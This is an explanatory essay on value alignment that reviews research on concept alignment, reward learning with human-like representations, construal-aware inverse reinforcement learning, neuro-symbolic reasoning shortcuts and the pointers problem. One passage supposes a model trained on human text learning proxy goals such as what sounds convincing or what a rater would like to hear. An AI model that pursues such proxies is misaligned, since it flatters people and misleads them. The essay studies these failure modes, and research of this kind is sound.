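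The agent represented each action only by its similarity to the others, according to one of 20 language models. These similarities stayed fixed while the agent learned how to score actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. Then it had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

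Agents whose similarities were closer to people's got more reward. For morality, the rank correlation between closeness and reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. For honesty, it was 0.08 and 0.41. The exception was difficulty, where the correlation on new actions was negative, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

The claim that such agents also learn more safely has less support. For morality, agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions (those people rated below 50) during learning. Wynn and colleagues report that these agents chose actions just under the cutoff and took far fewer very bad ones. On new actions, the more human-like agents clearly took fewer bad actions.

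The researchers also tried an alien notion of similarity, under which two actions are alike if their descriptions have nearly the same number of characters:

| The agent judges similarity | Reward | Average reward, learning | Bad actions, learning | Average reward, new actions | Bad actions, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as people do | morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| by length | morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
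| as people do | length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| by length | length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

An agent that judged similarity by the length of descriptions did very poorly at learning morality but well at learning a reward for long descriptions, at least on the actions it had practised. So a representation helps with some goals and not others. Human-like representations help with values because people's ratings depend on the same distinctions as their similarity judgements.

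The language models were not very human-like, with correlations to people's similarity judgements ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. In a further test, nine chatbots chose the actions directly, and the link between similarity to people and reward almost vanished (a correlation of 0.1) because the chatbots rarely chose badly.

For the question of which goal a learner acquires, a bigger limitation is that the experiment had no counterpart to the end of the level, meaning a second quantity that matched the human ratings on the first 25 actions and departed from them on the rest. In each run, the reward followed a single quantity, either a human rating or the description's length. The results show that human-like representations help an agent generalize a value from a few cases, but not that such an agent would choose the value over a proxy that fits those cases equally well.

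### When the learner ignores the person's concepts

Concepts also matter when a system infers a person's goal from their actions. People often plan with a simplified picture of their situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call this a *construal* in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane without realising that it is one, and an observer who assumes they know might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

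Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in mazes made of solid blocks. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. Some walkers noticed the notches and others treated every block as solid. Each walker crossed three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. A walker who ignored the notches could reach the pink goal in only one of the mazes. These are the goals that each kind of walker would reach:

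| Walker | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | pink | pink | pink |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | pink | yellow | yellow |
| Prefers yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the walker knows the maze, so it cannot represent the case in the second row. Given three paths from such a walker, it confidently chose yellow, because yellow matched two of them and neither preference fitted all three. A version that inferred the preference and the construal together chose pink. The data could favour the right explanation only in this version, because only its hypothesis class included that explanation.

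The larger class also needs more data. If the observer had seen only mazes 2 and 3, both "prefers yellow" and "prefers pink but ignores notches" would have fitted the paths. The reward-only method would have left only "prefers yellow", which is wrong.

People make this kind of inference fairly well. Of 100 participants who watched the same paths, 70% correctly said that the walker who ignored the notches preferred pink, and at least 98% were right about each of the other three walkers. The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.970, and the reward-only method's at 0.757. Because there were only four scenarios, neither correlation is strong evidence on its own, and the reward-only method's total failure in the hard case is better evidence.

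Rane and colleagues also derive a bound on how much performance a learner could lose by assuming the true dynamics $T$ when the person plans with simplified ones, $\tilde T$:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\big\lVert T(\cdot|s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot|s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the last term is at most 2. Mistaking a notch for a wall makes it exactly 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, but total discounted reward can only range from −10 to 10. So in a maze like this, the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss.

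The joint method succeeded because the researchers knew which feature walkers might overlook and wrote it into the model. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features.

### Labels that check only the conclusion

Some AI systems have human concepts built into them. In a *neuro-symbolic* system, a network assigns concepts to an input, and fixed logical rules derive an answer from them. Suppose the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule adds them. The training data include the correct sums but not the correct digits. If the training pictures show only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, the network can get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, or by reading every 0 as 1, every 1 as 0 and every 2 as 1, because 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. The second reading is a *reasoning shortcut*, which gives the right answers with the wrong concepts.

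Marconato and colleagues showed how to count such readings in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\alpha$ the function that turns them into the concepts the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. The readings that fit the training data are

$$\{\,\alpha \;:\; \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ that occurs in training}\,\}.$$

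The members of this consistent set are meanings for the concepts rather than goals. In the example, adding a picture of 0 + 0 = 0 would leave only the correct reading. But more data aren't always enough. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) considers two bits and a rule that reports whether exactly one of them is on. There are four possible inputs, and the network could turn each into any of four pairs of bits, so it has $4^4 = 256$ possible readings. Two pairs match the label for each input, so $2^4 = 16$ readings fit even if training covers every input. One is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

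If the network must read each bit separately, using the same function for both, only four readings are possible, and two of them fit the answers. One is correct and the other swaps 0 and 1 throughout. Restricting the network's design removes most of the ambiguity. The answers cannot distinguish the remaining two readings, but a single picture labelled with its bit would be enough to do so.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) counts $(2^k)^{2^k}$ possible readings for $k$ yes-or-no concepts, which is about 16.8 million for three. If the rule reports only whether an odd number of the three is on, 65,536 of those readings fit. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that one version of counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting all the solutions of a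 logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. A network can also mix several of the fitting readings at random, and *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) points out that infinitely many such mixtures may fit equally well.

A system can group its inputs exactly as people do and still get the concepts wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) studies networks that sort inputs into clusters, one for each concept. Such a network may put all the pictures of a 1 in the same cluster but label that cluster "0". A measure of the grouping alone would show perfect agreement with people.

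Such a mistake is harmless as long as the system applies the rule it trained with, but it causes errors if the designers reuse the concepts in a new rule. A network that swaps 0 and 1 still answers "is exactly one bit on?" correctly, but it answers "are both bits on?" wrongly whenever the two bits match. A goal such as "give honest answers" has the same weakness if it depends on the system's own concept of honesty and the designers have checked only some consequence of that concept.

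### What an alien feature does to the set

A feature can enlarge or shrink the set of goals consistent with training, depending on which observations it separates and whether training covers the combinations it creates. Knowing that the feature is alien to people isn't enough to predict which will happen.

An alien feature, such as a pattern in photographs that people can't see but networks use to recognise dogs, adds fitting goals if it always accompanies the intended feature in training. Suppose $m$ such features each match the intended one perfectly, and a goal can be any function of all $m+1$ features. Only two of the $2^{m+1}$ combinations then appear in training, so $2^{\,2^{m+1}-2}$ goals fit. One extra feature gives four goals, two give 64 and three give 16,384. The designers could rule out the unintended ones with examples in which the features disagree, but they can't deliberately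 construct such examples for a pattern they can't see.

An alien feature can instead hide a distinction that the intended goal depends on. For example, a learner that represents acts only by the length of their descriptions cannot tell a kind act from a cruel one when the descriptions are equally long. If a learner has only such features, few or no goals may fit its training data, and designers who measure ambiguity by counting the goals that fit may mistake this for progress. When the features hide the distinction only outside the training data, as with the learner that could detect only the end of the level, a single goal may remain, and it will be the wrong one.

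Some alien features only re-encode familiar information. The student that reverses nearly every comparison is an extreme case, since it looks almost nothing like its teacher but learns just as quickly. As in the four-bit example, such a re-encoding affects learning only if the learner is restricted or biased, but it will always make the goal harder for people to recognise when they examine the network.

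A learner with alien features may also lack the concept that a proxy depends on, which leaves one fewer goal open. AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, so it has no obvious way to represent a spectator and couldn't easily acquire the goal of playing moves that impress one. A model trained on human text could, and its human-like concepts also make other proxies available, such as what sounds convincing or what a rater would like to hear. A system with no concept of an evaluator couldn't learn to imitate one. But a system that answers people's questions has to know something about people, and one that knew nothing about them would probably also lack the concept of an honest answer.

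### Values about things that may not exist

Wentworth raises a harder issue in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things in the world, such as other people's happiness, not their own sensations or estimates. But the things they value are variables in their own model of the world, and they infer these variables without ever observing them directly.

He imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without it. They give low ranks to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Asking them to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions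 may not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

Even an ideal reasoner's behaviour doesn't reveal what it values about things its choices never affect. For example, a person can care about the happiness of strangers whose lives they will never influence, and none of their choices will show it.

Some of the variables may also match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If an AI system adopts that person's model, it will predict the world badly, and if it uses its own model, the person's goal has no input. This *ontology mismatch* can also arise inside a single agent. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent defines its goal over the states of one model, replaces that model with a better one, and finds that the goal is no longer well defined.

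Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the developers and the system share their variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption the problem they study is hard even to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

Wentworth thinks that some concepts, unlike "ghost", refer to patterns that an alien with a completely different model of the world could still find. For example, the alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, and so find what the word "tree" refers to. The theorems on natural latents make this precise for idealised learners, but they don't help with a concept that has no such pattern behind it, or with one whose boundaries people haven't settled.

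Concepts often have unsettled boundaries when circumstances change. Suppose a learner describes patients by three variables: whether the heart is beating, whether the lungs are working and whether the brain is active. In ordinary cases, all three are on or all three are off. Six of the eight combinations are missing from such data, so $2^6 = 64$ definitions of "alive" fit. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had failed, doctors needed an answer for one of the missing combinations. No label existed for it because people had not yet decided. Their decision depended partly on what they needed the concept for, including when to stop treatment.

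Some proposals for safe AI try to avoid teaching a system human values. The system would learn only human concepts, from factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and people would use its answers to judge plans themselves. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that this fails for plans that lead to very unfamiliar situations. People revise their concepts in such situations, and how they revise them depends on their values, which the factual questions are designed to leave out.

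The essay is short and offers an argument, not a proof, and factual questions may contain more information about values than it assumes. People's answers to borderline cases reflect what they use a concept for, and a model that has read legal and medical debates has seen people extend many concepts to new cases. But those examples still fit more than one rule for extending a concept to the next unfamiliar case.
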